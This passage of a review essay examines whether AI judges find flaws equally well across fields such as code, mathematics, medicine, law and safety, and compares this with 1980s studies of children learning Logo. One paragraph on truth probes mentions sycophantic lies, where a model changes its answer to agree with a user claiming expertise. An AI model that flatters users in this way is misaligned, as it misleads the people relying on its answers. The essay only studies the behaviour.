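The medical answers contain natural errors. GPT-4 got most of the difficult exam questions wrong, and clinicians explained the flaws in its reasoning. In the last collection, models argued for opposite answers to questions about surgery, American law and Lojban, a constructed language with a formal grammar. Experts then marked each sentence of the arguments as sound or flawed.

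Recchia and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and early 2025. Each score in the table is the average of two rates: the share of flawed items the model rejected and the share of sound items it accepted. A model that guessed, accepted everything or rejected everything would score 50.

| Material | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
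| Code | 97 | 87 | 75 | 70 | 68 |
| Mathematics and related subjects | 88 | 82 | 73 | 77 | 75 |
| Graduate-level science | 76 | 75 | 67 | 70 | 61 |
| Medical exam answers | 89 | 87 | 75 | 73 | 62 |
| Surgery | 89 | 86 | 84 | 86 | 71 |
| Lojban | 79 | 81 | 76 | 79 | 71 |
| Law | 70 | 89 | 81 | 76 | 71 |

Scores in different rows are not comparable, because nobody knows whether a subtle bug is as hard to find as a subtle legal mistake. A model may score 97 on code and 79 on Lojban only because the bugs were easier to find than the Lojban mistakes. The order of the models within each row is more informative.

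That order is fairly stable except for OpenAI's o3-mini, which is first in five of the seven rows and last in law. Rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. It is 0.9 between code and surgery but zero between code and law, entirely because of o3-mini, since the other four models are in the same order in both fields. o3-mini's d′, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, is about 3.8 on code and 1.4 on law. The model caught 98% of the faulty programs but only 49% of the flawed legal sentences.

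The law collection covers only ten questions, so o3-mini's result could partly be bad luck. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on law runs from 58% to 85%. But o3-mini also did badly at explaining the flaws. Its explanation matched the experts' for 46% of the flawed legal sentences, compared with 82% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the intervals for these two figures do not overlap. A plausible reason is that o3-mini knows less about American contract and evidence law than larger models do, since it is a small model that OpenAI built mainly for reasoning in science, mathematics and coding. If so, a model can be an excellent critic in several fields and a poor one in another because it lacks the facts, as both the subject-knowledge view and the shared-procedure view predict. Repeating the test with the relevant legal rules in the prompt would show whether missing legal knowledge was the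 problem.

Models can also reject a flawed answer without correctly explaining what is wrong with it, as Saunders and colleagues found. GPT-4o rejected 75% of the flawed science solutions but identified the first error in only 41%. Llama rejected 24% of the flawed medical answers and gave the clinicians' reason for 5%. A Claude model judged whether the explanations matched, which may have helped the other Claude models, though o3-mini still outscored them on medicine, mathematics and Lojban.

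How readily each model rejected work also varied by field. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 62% of the sound science solutions but only 19% of the sound legal sentences. Llama rejected 46% of the sound science solutions. In medicine, it rejected none of the sound answers but accepted 76% of the flawed ones. A prompt that made Llama strict enough for medicine might therefore make it reject nearly everything in science.

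The choice of flaws may also have put GPT-4o at a disadvantage. The code collection contains only bugs that GPT-4 had missed, and most of the medical answers contain mistakes that GPT-4 had made. GPT-4o is a later model from the same developer and may share some of those weaknesses.

Current models are much stronger than these five, so the scores in the table are well out of date. But later studies suggest that newer models, too, judge better in some fields than in others.

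### Small judges that can see the right answer

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, as judges. Two models, one of which was also a judge, answered questions from eight benchmarks, and each judge had to say whether the answers were correct. The judges also saw the reference answers, so in principle they only had to compare each answer with its reference. The study therefore separates judging from solving more than most do.

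Even with the reference answer, the judges' accuracy depended on the subject. The best judges were right 92 to 97% of the time on mathematics but only 76 to 80% on HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Laddha and colleagues attribute the difference to the common sense that HellaSwag requires. This explains only part of the difference, because a judge with the reference answer does not need to work out the right continuation. The judge may have trouble matching a rambling answer to the right option, or may rely on its own judgment instead of the reference.

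The gap between mathematics and general reasoning also varied between model families. When the judges had to answer in a single word, Qwen2.5-7B scored 95.9% on mathematics and 58.7% on three benchmarks of general reasoning. The top models in the Qwen 3 and Phi-4 families had gaps of only about 10 points. Laddha and colleagues suspect that Qwen 2.5's developers trained it heavily on mathematics, but did not test this. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Phi-4-mini, with about half as many parameters as Qwen2.5-7B, was almost 11 points more accurate overall.

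Part of the gap came from the one-word limit. Qwen2.5-7B's overall accuracy rose from 77.5% to 86.6% when it could reason before giving a verdict. Qwen3-4B's rose from 71% to 95% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. On mathematics, though, most judges did at least as well without reasoning. The result of a comparison between fields can therefore depend on how much the judges are allowed to write.

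The researchers also asked the judges to grade open-ended work from 1 to 5. Across all 16 models, judges that were more accurate on right-or-wrong questions also tended to grade summaries more like humans did (a correlation of 0.84) and conversations more like two much larger models did (0.61). The judges ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, so overall ability could account for most of both correlations.

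One rough control is to compare only models of similar strength. The five best judges of right-or-wrong questions were all between 88% and 90% accurate, and their ranking on conversations was nearly the reverse of their ranking on those questions, with a rank correlation of −0.7. Phi-4 ranked first of all 16 judges on right-or-wrong questions but ninth on conversations. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of the same model with extra training in reasoning, ranked fifth on right-or-wrong questions and first on conversations.

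A difference of about a point among five models isn't enough to establish that the skills are opposed. The standard for conversations is also questionable, because judges were scored on their agreement with two large AI models, which may favor judges that resemble those models. On summaries, where people set the standard, Phi-4 again came first. The results do show that a correlation of 0.61 across a wide range of models doesn't help much in choosing among the best few.

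*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) also gave judges the reference answer, but used about 4,000 university-level and competition questions in four sciences. The model QwQ-32B wrote long solutions, and experts labelled each one as agreeing or disagreeing with the reference. The table shows the accuracy of five of the nine general-purpose judges, all of which could write up to about 4,000 tokens.

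| Judge | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.9 | 86.7 | 89.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.1 | 95.4 | 85.3 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.8 | 95.1 | 88.0 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.4 | 97.0 | 92.6 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7 | 95.9 | 83.8 | 83.4 |

Mathematics was the easiest field to judge in SLMJury and one of the hardest here. A school-level problem usually ends in a number, which is easy to compare with the answer key. An advanced problem may end in a formula that can be written in many ways, which the judge has to recognise as equivalent. Knowing that a problem is mathematical is therefore not enough to predict how well a judge will do.

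The order of the models changed a great deal between subjects. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between mathematics and chemistry was 0.73, but it was only 0.15 between mathematics and physics and about −0.2 between mathematics and biology. Qwen2.5-7B was fourth on mathematics and last on biology. The physics scores are too close together for their order to mean much, but the biology scores range from 55% to 84%, so the low correlation with biology is harder to dismiss. All nine models are versions of Qwen or were built on it, so they cover a narrow range of designs.

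VerifyBench also shows that a judge can easily become stricter without becoming more accurate. When Qwen2.5-7B could write only eight tokens, it accepted 92% of the correct mathematical solutions. With the longer limit it accepted 48%, but its overall accuracy stayed at 78% because it also accepted fewer incorrect ones.

### Safety judges across languages and policies

Safety judges decide whether a request to a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply, breaks a set of rules. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on three collections: requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese; English requests containing slang or events from after July 2024; and a public benchmark of replies to unsafe requests.

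Although all three tests are about safety, a judge's score on one did not significantly predict its score on another. Claude 3.5 Haiku was among the worst judges of the multilingual requests but was the best judge of the requests with new slang. Rankings also changed with the language, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet first in Korean and seventh in Japanese.

With only 13 models as judges, a non-significant result is weak evidence that there is no correlation. With so few models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The same problem affects its comparison with general ability. Alloula and colleagues conclude that a model's capabilities do not indicate how well it judges safety, but scores on tests of general and multilingual knowledge correlated with judging at 0.62 and 0.68 on average in the two collections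 the researchers built. These correlations are substantial but leave room for many exceptions, so a developer who wants the best judge for Japanese still has to test models in Japanese.

One of their experiments resembles the test proposed earlier, in which critics receive facts they lack. Many of the English requests are impossible to judge without knowing a new expression. For example, "LeBron" has become a euphemism for masturbation, which changes the meaning of an apparently harmless question about a neighbour's child. When the researchers added a short explanation of the expression, the judges' F1 scores rose by 0.06 on average, or about 10%, and some of the smaller models caught up with GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Irrelevant explanations made almost no difference. Relevant explanations did not consistently help on the multilingual requests, probably because most of the judges already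 knew the terms. Some judges had therefore done worse because they lacked knowledge that they could use once they had it.

The judges were much worse at adopting a different standard. Alloula and colleagues rewrote the rules so that, for example, any mention of sex was unsafe and any mention of self-harm was safe. On the multilingual requests, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts under the new rules, but they changed only about 5%. Most of them had no trouble applying an absurd rule that only ball sports were unsafe. They also followed the rewritten rules more than twice as well when the prompt asked them to sort requests into "category 1" and "category 2" without mentioning safety. The judges evidently understood the rules but kept applying the standard of safety they had learned in training.

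Standards differ between fields, as McPeck and Willingham stressed, so a judge that knows the subject can still apply the wrong standard. For instance, a model that has learned what a good general answer looks like might keep using that standard after a hospital tells it to follow the hospital's own guidelines.

### Rapid progress on planted errors

General-purpose models have improved extremely fast in some fields. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) study AI systems that look for errors in economics papers about the effects of policies such as taxes or subsidies. The two economists had used AI to generate 1,000 such papers, too many to check by hand. They drew up a list of error types, called CRED, and measured how often different models found an error of a known type in a paper.

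The first reasoning models, from about eighteen months before the study, caught around 30% of the errors in papers that contained one error each. By February 2026 the best models caught about five in six, and in July 2026 OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99%. The lowest cost of catching half the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

The 99% recall was measured under favourable conditions. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott report that recall falls when a paper contains several errors, as bad papers often do. They measured precision, the share of reported errors that are real, on an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so there is no matching precision figure for the model that reached 99%. The models' stated confidence was too unreliable to show when a person needed to check the result. The benchmark covers only the kinds of error on the CRED list, which its makers do not consider complete.

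*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, November 2025), a benchmark, gives a very different impression. It contains 713 errors that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 inserted into papers from a leading machine-learning conference. Each error undermined one of the paper's main claims, and the researchers filtered out trivial ones. The model being tested had to rank the passages most likely to contain an error.

| Model | Error among first 3 passages | Error among first 10 passages |
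|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT-5's score doubled when it could name ten passages, while Gemini's rose by only four points. Recall can depend heavily on how many flaws a critic is allowed to name, which is another reason to want a false-alarm rate alongside the 99% from CRED.

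The FLAWS and CRED results are three months apart. Models improved in that time, but the tests also differ. FLAWS accepts an answer only if it points to the right passage, its errors do not come from a fixed list, and its papers are about machine learning, not economics. The difference between 39% on FLAWS and 83% on CRED therefore can't show that models are better at finding flaws in economics papers than in machine learning papers. Showing that would require a study that plants comparable errors in both kinds of paper and tests the same models on them.

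*MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can detect an error in a clinical note, find the sentence that contains it and correct it. It covers ten types of medical error, defined with clinicians, from wrong diagnoses to misread laboratory values. Most of the cases come from exam questions, with the correct answer in one version of the note and a plausible wrong answer in another. The English, Arabic and Chinese notes come from separate sources and are not translations of one another.

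The researchers tested general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, along with models specialised in medicine or in one language. They found notable gaps in performance, especially outside English. Having much less Arabic medical text in the training data is a more likely explanation than harder cases, since the annotators rated 65% of the English notes as hard but only 16% of the Arabic ones. If so, skill at finding flaws can fail to transfer between languages even within the same subject.

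### Health and legal advice, and agreement with experts

Judges of advice are usually assessed by how often they agree with experts. FindTheFlaws comes close to this test with its surgical and legal arguments, because qualified doctors and lawyers checked every sentence. o3-mini agreed with the experts' verdict 91% of the time on surgery, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed 89% of the time on law. An additional lawyer who checked the same legal sentences agreed with the original reviewers 90% of the time.

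These figures leave out cases that experts find hard, because Recchia and colleagues excluded sentences on which the reviewers disagreed, about a fifth of the total in both fields. A model that matches experts on the remaining sentences may be no use on the disputed ones, where there is no agreed answer to match. Real advice contains many such sentences, for example on whether a patient with mild symptoms should wait or have a scan.

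The answer key for the medical exam questions is open to dispute. Two clinicians reviewed each of the 319 questions, typically spending about half an hour, and agreed only 61% of the time. For 97 questions, neither chose the answer in the key. Recchia and colleagues dropped those questions and had other clinicians judge GPT-4's answers to the rest. These clinicians caught 44% of the wrong answers, while o3-mini caught 78%. But most of the first reviewers practised in Britain and the exam is American, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences in medical practice. A model trained on many American exam questions has an advantage on this test that it might not have with a British patient.

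Checking sentence by sentence also fails to catch omissions, such as the missing warning in the earlier advice about paracetamol. Personal advice is even harder to judge, because whether someone should leave a job or lend money to a relative depends on what that person values, so two sensible advisers can disagree without either having made a mistake. None of the studies in this section tests judges on personal advice.

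### Whether the gaps between fields are closing

Gains in general ability have made models better judges in almost every field that researchers have measured, but they do not reliably close the gaps between fields. In FindTheFlaws, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on all seven kinds of material, and the gap between a model's best and worst scores shrank from 17 points to 14. Yet the gap between code and Lojban widened. The older model scored 75 on code and 76 on Lojban, while the newer one scored 87 and 81.

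The gap between fields closes more clearly among the small judges. Qwen2.5-7B's scores in mathematics and general reasoning differ by 37 points, while those of the top Qwen 3 models differ by about 10. Since Phi-4-mini also did well with fewer parameters, the cause is more likely broader or better training than size. Gabburo and colleagues found something similar in document reading, where a model's family explained more of the variation in scores than its number of parameters did, and the gap between the strongest and weakest languages did not close as models grew.

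Scores near 100% can also make gaps between fields look smaller than they are. In an invented example, a judge is wrong about 10% of programs and 40% of legal opinions, and its successor is wrong about 1% and 4%. The gap falls from 30 points to 3, but the successor is still four times as likely to be wrong about a legal opinion as about a program.

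## Whether a judge must be able to solve the problem

A model may judge better in some fields than in others because it is better at solving problems in those fields. Without an answer key, a judge may have to work out the right answer itself and compare. If that were all judging involved, skill at finding flaws would transfer only as far as ability in the subject does. Training a critic on code would help it check medical advice only if the training also made it better at medicine.

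### When checking is easier than solving

The usual counter-argument is that checking can take far less ability than solving. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, even without knowing how to factorise. Finding those factors by dividing 8,051 by each prime in turn takes 23 divisions. For a number hundreds of digits long, the search can be impractical even for a computer, while multiplying the factors still takes an instant.

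Someone judging a medical recommendation usually has no such shortcut. Suppose a doctor recommends a thiazide diuretic, a common type of drug for high blood pressure. To confirm that this is the best choice, a judge has to consider the patient's other conditions, the alternative drugs and the evidence for each, which is most of what the doctor had to do. The patient's outcome doesn't settle it either, because a patient who does well on this drug might have done better on another.

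But rejecting the recommendation can be much easier than confirming it. If the patient has gout, a judge who knows that thiazides can trigger attacks can object without knowing which drug would be best. A critic often needs less knowledge than a solver, but still needs the specific fact that exposes the flaw. This fits the shared-procedure view.

*Why Code, Why Now* (2026) says that code is easy to check partly because many of its errors have a definite location. A type error, such as adding a number to a word, can be traced to a particular line, whereas nothing comparable shows where the meaning of a sentence goes wrong. But this advantage is limited to errors that software can detect by rule. The earlier program that returned 0 for a list of negative numbers contains no type error, and a critic can find the bug only by working out what the program should return.

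### Models that solve a problem and misjudge the answers

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how closely a model's ability to judge answers tracks its ability to solve the problems, using 11 models and 21 tasks. Each model answered a set of questions, then judged the answers that three other, generally weaker models gave to the same questions.

On most tasks, better solvers were also better judges. Individual models scored much higher when judging answers to questions they had answered correctly. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 88.8 on questions it had solved and 32.7 on those it got wrong.

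This gap is misleading because the judges approved answers too readily. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers they approved was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. Questions that are easy for the judge tend to be easy for other models too, so most of the answers to them are correct, and a lenient judge will usually be right. The F1 score here is calculated from approvals instead of complaints. In an invented example, a judge that approved every answer without reading it would score 89 on questions where 80% of the answers were correct and 33 where only 20% were. Llama's scores are almost the same.

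Lin and colleagues therefore used partial correlation to measure how strongly solving a question correlates with judging an answer to it when the correctness of that answer is held constant. They calculated this for every model on three main tests: MMLU-Pro, school mathematics and writing. Of the 33 correlations, 25 were below 0.3, eight were between 0.3 and 0.5, and none was higher. On MMLU-Pro they ranged from 0.13 to 0.29. The researchers don't report the correlations without this control, so the gaps in F1 are the main indication of how strong the link looked without it.

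They conclude that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to answer. That conclusion is too strong, because correlations between yes-or-no outcomes are limited when one outcome is rare. If a judge solves 95% of the questions and gives the right verdict on 80% of the answers, the ordinary correlation can't exceed 0.46, even if the judge gives the wrong verdict on every question it can't solve. This limit matters most for the school mathematics, where the best models made very few mistakes, and less for MMLU-Pro.

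Stronger evidence comes from the MMLU-Pro questions that the judge had solved and the other model had got wrong. The judge could have caught every mistake by comparing the other model's answer with its own, and it was instructed to solve each question before giving a verdict. Even so, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 had F1 scores of only about 60% on these questions. Seeing a wrong answer seems to have made the judges less likely to reach the right one.

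The researchers then gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. Partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 exceeded 0.5. Some reached 0.9 on the writing test, but there the answer was a choice between two replies, so the judge only had to check whether the other model had made the same choice. On MMLU-Pro, the method improved verdicts only for models that could answer more than half of the questions correctly. A judge with a wrong reference may reject a correct answer because it doesn't match.

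How much a judge needs to be able to solve the problem therefore depends partly on how it works. A judge that relies on its own answers will judge about as unevenly across fields as it solves problems, as the subject-knowledge view predicts. One that examines the reasoning it is given might do better in fields where it can't produce the answer, but it might also approve a persuasive mistake.

### Training judges to use what they know

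Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, found a similar failure in models that choose the better of two answers. The models misjudged 14% to 37% of the problems they could solve. Guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time, so the weakest judges gained little from being able to find the answer. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B solved an algebra problem whose answer was 10. But when it compared two solutions to the same problem, it accepted one that ended in 4 and criticised the one that ended in 10.

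Models that were better at solving the problems were still better judges on average, and putting the correct answer in the prompt raised judging accuracy to about 95% for all the models. The judges made mistakes both because they didn't know the answer and because they failed to use it when they did.

S2J, short for Solve-to-Judge, addresses the second problem. The judge writes its own solution before giving a verdict, and earns half a point for a correct solution and half a point for a correct verdict. Creative writing and similar tasks have no correct solution, so a separate reward model scores the judge's attempt. The judge earns the half point for its solution if this score is closer to the score of the answer people preferred than to the other answer's score. If the reward model ranks the other answer above the one people preferred, only the verdict counts.

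The next table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. Each pair in the objective test has one correct and one incorrect answer. The preference test measures agreement with people's choices. The last column gives the share of solvable problems that the model misjudged, averaged over three sets of objective questions.

| Training | Objective test | Preference test | Solvable problems misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
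| None | 56.7 | 60.4 | 37.3 |
| Reward for solutions only | 53.4 | 52.5 | 44.5 |
| Reward for verdicts only | 62.5 | 62.7 | 30.4 |
| Reward for both (S2J) | 65.5 | 64.3 | 21.1 |
| S2J, mathematics data only | 62.8 | 54.7 | 20.9 |

Rewarding solutions alone made the model a worse judge, which is hard to explain if judging is just solving again. Rewarding both solving and judging brought the largest improvement, on objective and subjective tasks alike. But Sun and colleagues measured the gap between solving and judging only on objective tasks, so their finding that it narrowed applies only to those. For a poem or a letter, it isn't clear what it would mean for the judge to have "solved" the problem.

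In the bottom row, training on mathematics alone raised the objective score by 6.1 points but lowered the preference score by 5.7. The model learned to use its own solutions when judging, but became worse at predicting which replies people would prefer. Perhaps it had learned to look for a single right answer and mark down anything different, which works better for algebra than for conversation. The preference score recovered fully only when the researchers added examples of human preferences.

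This result counts against the idea that any training in judging builds a general skill. It also contrasts with CodeScaler, where further training on code improved a reward model's chat scores, although that model had already learned to judge conversation. The shared-procedure view fits S2J best. A model can learn the habit of working out an answer before judging, and this helped when the question had an answer that the model could find.

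### Whether models carry one internal signal of error

Researchers can also look inside a model to see whether it registers errors in the same way in every field. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations to predict something about the text, such as whether an answer is correct. A linear probe multiplies each activation h by a learned weight w and adds up the results:

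score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. If the direction that separates right from wrong answers in history also does so in mathematics, the model may have a common signal of error, as we would expect if the general-skill view is right. Researchers usually measure a probe by the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct item above a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

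Orgad, Toker and colleagues ran an influential early test in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024). They had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions from ten datasets, labelled the answers as right or wrong, and trained a probe on each dataset. The probes worked best at the tokens containing the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one Mistral model, the probes scored 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on mathematics.

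When the researchers tested each probe on the other datasets, most scores were above 0.5. This was weak evidence of a general signal, because a simple measure of the model's confidence in the words of its answer usually did as well or better. The probes beat that measure mainly when the training and test tasks needed similar skills. Probes trained on one kind of factual recall worked on other kinds, and the same was true of common-sense reasoning. Probes mostly failed to transfer between unlike tasks, such as recalling facts and judging whether a film review was positive. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several skill-specific signals of truth.

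In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with three other small models and seven datasets. Probes again transferred between sets of general-knowledge questions, but not to or from biology or mathematics. Neither training a probe on all the datasets except the target nor combining the directions from those datasets solved the problem. We would expect this on the subject-knowledge view if each subject had its own way of marking errors.

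Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues partly overturned this picture in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). They trained probes on the larger Llama 3.3 70B to recognise five types of true and false statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. The same probes almost entirely failed, scoring about 0.55, to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. But a single probe trained on all the types together, including sycophantic lies, worked well on every one.

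Ying and colleagues conclude that both general and subject-specific signals exist. They also show that the usual measure of the angle between two probes can mislead, because it gives directions in which the activations hardly vary as much weight as the others. When they corrected for this, the similarity between two probes predicted almost perfectly how well one would work on the other's data. Azizian and colleagues' finding that their probes pointed in different directions is therefore weaker evidence of separate signals than it seemed, but the correction doesn't affect their finding that the probes failed on new tasks. Ying and colleagues trained their combined probe on examples of every type, so its success doesn't show that it would work in a field that was not in its training data.

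Models also may not use the general signal. When the researchers shifted the activations of a smaller Llama model along the general direction, it became slightly worse at favouring correct answers to factual questions, while shifts along most of the subject-specific directions made it slightly better. The test covered only factual questions, which gave directions learned from facts an advantage. Still, even if a probe can read a signal, the model may not rely on it when writing a verdict.

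### Where difficulty matters more than subject

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) varied both the subject and the difficulty of the statements. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on one-step calculations such as 37 + 15 = 52 also recognised true and false statements about which country a city is in. Its average score was 0.96, rising to 1.0 when the prompt asked the model to assess the statement. But a probe trained on two-step calculations transferred less well to three-step ones, scoring below 0.65, even though both were arithmetic.

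A likely reason is that the model had not worked out the answer. The probe reads the activations at the end of the statement, so the model has to do the whole calculation before it writes anything. If it can't, it has no basis for detecting an error. On this explanation, even the internal signal depends on solving the problem. However, Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the models could solve these problems, and the harder statements were also longer.

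A probe can fail even when the signal is present. The researchers also asked the models to assess statements about how many cities in a list are in a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, but one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The model did contain a signal for errors in the longer lists, but in a form that the first probe could not detect. With only two cities, the model can check each one without counting, so the two tasks may have required different methods. McPeck makes a similar objection to general skills, that the same achievement can come from different processes.

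### Features that respond to errors in code

Models also have internal signals of whether a program is correct. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) reports that, in four models, these signals distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones better than the models' confidence or reflections did. But the signal may be easier to read for some kinds of code than for others. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) finds that the best place in a model to read it reverses between two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and BigCodeBench.

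A probe finds only what researchers train it to predict. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and researchers then work out what each one responds to. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used this method on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that responds to a wide range of errors in code. It responded to the variable name "right" misspelled as "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, to division by zero, and to attempts to add a number to a piece of text.

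The feature did not respond to "rihgt" in walking directions written in English, so it doesn't detect typos in general. But this is a weak test of whether it detects errors outside code. A misspelled variable name makes a program fail because no variable has that name, while someone reading the directions still knows which way to turn. A fairer test would use an English instruction that can't work, such as directions down a street that doesn't exist, and a calculation with a faulty step.

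When the researchers increased the feature's strength, the model reported an error in a correct program. When they suppressed it, the model predicted the output that a faulty program would have produced without the bug. The feature affects whether the model treats code as faulty, but increasing it produced a false alarm, as a lower threshold for reporting flaws might. Templeton and colleagues suspect that many other features represent different kinds of error. Some features in the same model do respond to both code and English. One responds to code with security vulnerabilities and to abstract discussion of them, but recognising a topic in both forms is easier than recognising a mistake in both.

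*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that features in Google's Gemma 2 predicted incorrect programs with an F1 score of 0.82 but correct ones with 0.50. This could mean that the model has a clearer internal signal for particular faults than for correctness. But F1 also depends on how common each outcome is. If 70% of the programs were incorrect, labeling all of them incorrect would also score 0.82.

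### From internal signals to written critiques

A model's written critiques may succeed in a new field even if a probe fails there. The probe applies fixed weights to activations at particular points in the text, but when the model writes a critique, it can work through a calculation, look back at the question and revise its judgment. A model whose activations show no clear signal of error in (37 + 15) ÷ (12 − 8) = 14 may still find the mistake by writing 52 ÷ 4 = 13. It may also represent errors in code and medicine quite differently and still describe both correctly.

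A successful probe does not guarantee a good critique either. Orgad and colleagues had a model answer the same question 30 times and used a probe to choose among the answers. For some types of error, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points, even though the model did not produce the correct answer more often than others. A model can evidently contain information about which answer is right without expressing it in its output, which may help explain the gap that Saunders and colleagues found between discriminating and critiquing.

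None of these probing studies trained a model as a critic, so they leave open whether training a model to critique code would create or strengthen a common signal. Researchers could train probes on errors in code, calculations and medical advice before and after that training, and count the real flaws and false alarms in the model's written critiques. If the model's critiques of advice improved while the probe trained on code still failed to detect errors in advice, skill would have transferred without a common signal that a linear probe could detect. If that probe began to detect errors in advice but the critiques did not improve, the model would have gained a signal that it was not using.

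## Whether teaching people to debug helps them find other errors

In the early 1980s many American schools bought small computers and used them mainly to teach programming, partly because they believed learning to program would improve children's thinking in general. Papert hoped that children who debugged programs would learn to look for bugs in the rest of their work. The first careful studies found no general benefit from programming, but they did not measure whether children had become better at finding errors.

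### Logo and classroom chores

*Logo Programming and the Development of Planning Skills* (Pea and Kurland, 1984) studied children at a private school in Manhattan. The first experiment had 32 children, half of them aged 8 or 9 and half 11 or 12. In each age group, eight children were learning Logo and eight were not. The Logo teachers followed Papert's advice to let children discover things for themselves, so they mostly answered questions while the children worked on their own projects. The Logo group spent about 30 hours programming over the year.

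The test was to plan the shortest route around a classroom for one person doing six chores, such as watering the plants, washing the tables and feeding a hamster. The chores broke down into at least 39 separate actions, and doing them in the order listed meant a lot of unnecessary walking. Washing each table and pushing in its chairs on the same visit, for example, made the route shorter. Children could revise their plans as often as they liked, and they did the task twice, four months apart. A route as short as the researchers' benchmark scored 100, and one that was 30% longer scored 70. The table shows the average score for each group's last plan in each session.

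| Group | First session | Second session | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, learning Logo | 70.1 | 86.4 | 16.3 |
| Younger, not learning Logo | 46.8 | 67.4 | 20.6 |
| Older, learning Logo | 96.2 | 107.3 | 11.1 |
| Older, not learning Logo | 80.5 | 100.0 | 19.5 |

The Logo groups scored higher in both sessions, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the other children gained more between sessions. Some of the Logo groups' early lead may have come from programming, which they had been learning for about two months before the first session. But the researchers had picked Logo pupils who spent a lot of time at the computer, and those children may have been keener on puzzles to begin with. Pea and Kurland also found no advantage for the Logo groups in how they revised their plans or reasoned aloud.

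A year later they repeated the experiment with 64 children and a computer version of the task, in which the children gave a robot commands to carry out the chores. The programmers again did no better.

Pea and Kurland list seven benefits that enthusiasts expected from programming. One is better use of general problem-solving methods, including planning, which they tested. Another is learning that debugging is a "constructive and plannable activity" that helps with any kind of problem. A child who shortens a route looks for waste in it, but the plan contained no planted mistake for the child to find. The experiments are therefore evidence against broad claims for programming, but they provide little evidence about skill at finding flaws.

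### Pupils who had little to transfer

Most of the children had not learned to debug, which is a simpler reason to expect no transfer. Education Week (1983) reported on other tests that Pea gave to 50 pupils after 25 to 29 hours of Logo. When they had to predict what programming commands would do, they averaged 34 points out of 100, and only three scored above 75. Almost none did well at writing programs or at finding and fixing faults in them.

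Kurland, Pea and colleagues (1986), in *A study of the development of programming ability and thinking skills*, found no sign that even a second year of programming helped students with tasks that had the same logical structure as a program but didn't look like one. They followed 15 high-school students through that second year, with a lesson every weekday and an excellent teacher, and compared them with 13 students who had stopped after one year and 16 who had never programmed. In one task, students worked out someone's tuition fees from a set of nested rules, much as a computer follows nested "if" statements. However, many of the second-year students still had only a rudimentary understanding of programming.

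De Corte, Verschaffel and Schrooten (1992), reviewing this research in *Kognitive Effekte computergestützten Lernens*, blame three faults in the early studies. The children learned too little programming, the teachers did not show them how to use their skills elsewhere, and the tests often measured something other than what the lessons had taught. To avoid these faults, a study would have to teach a particular skill, check that the children had learned it, and test that skill on other material.

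### Teaching children to debug

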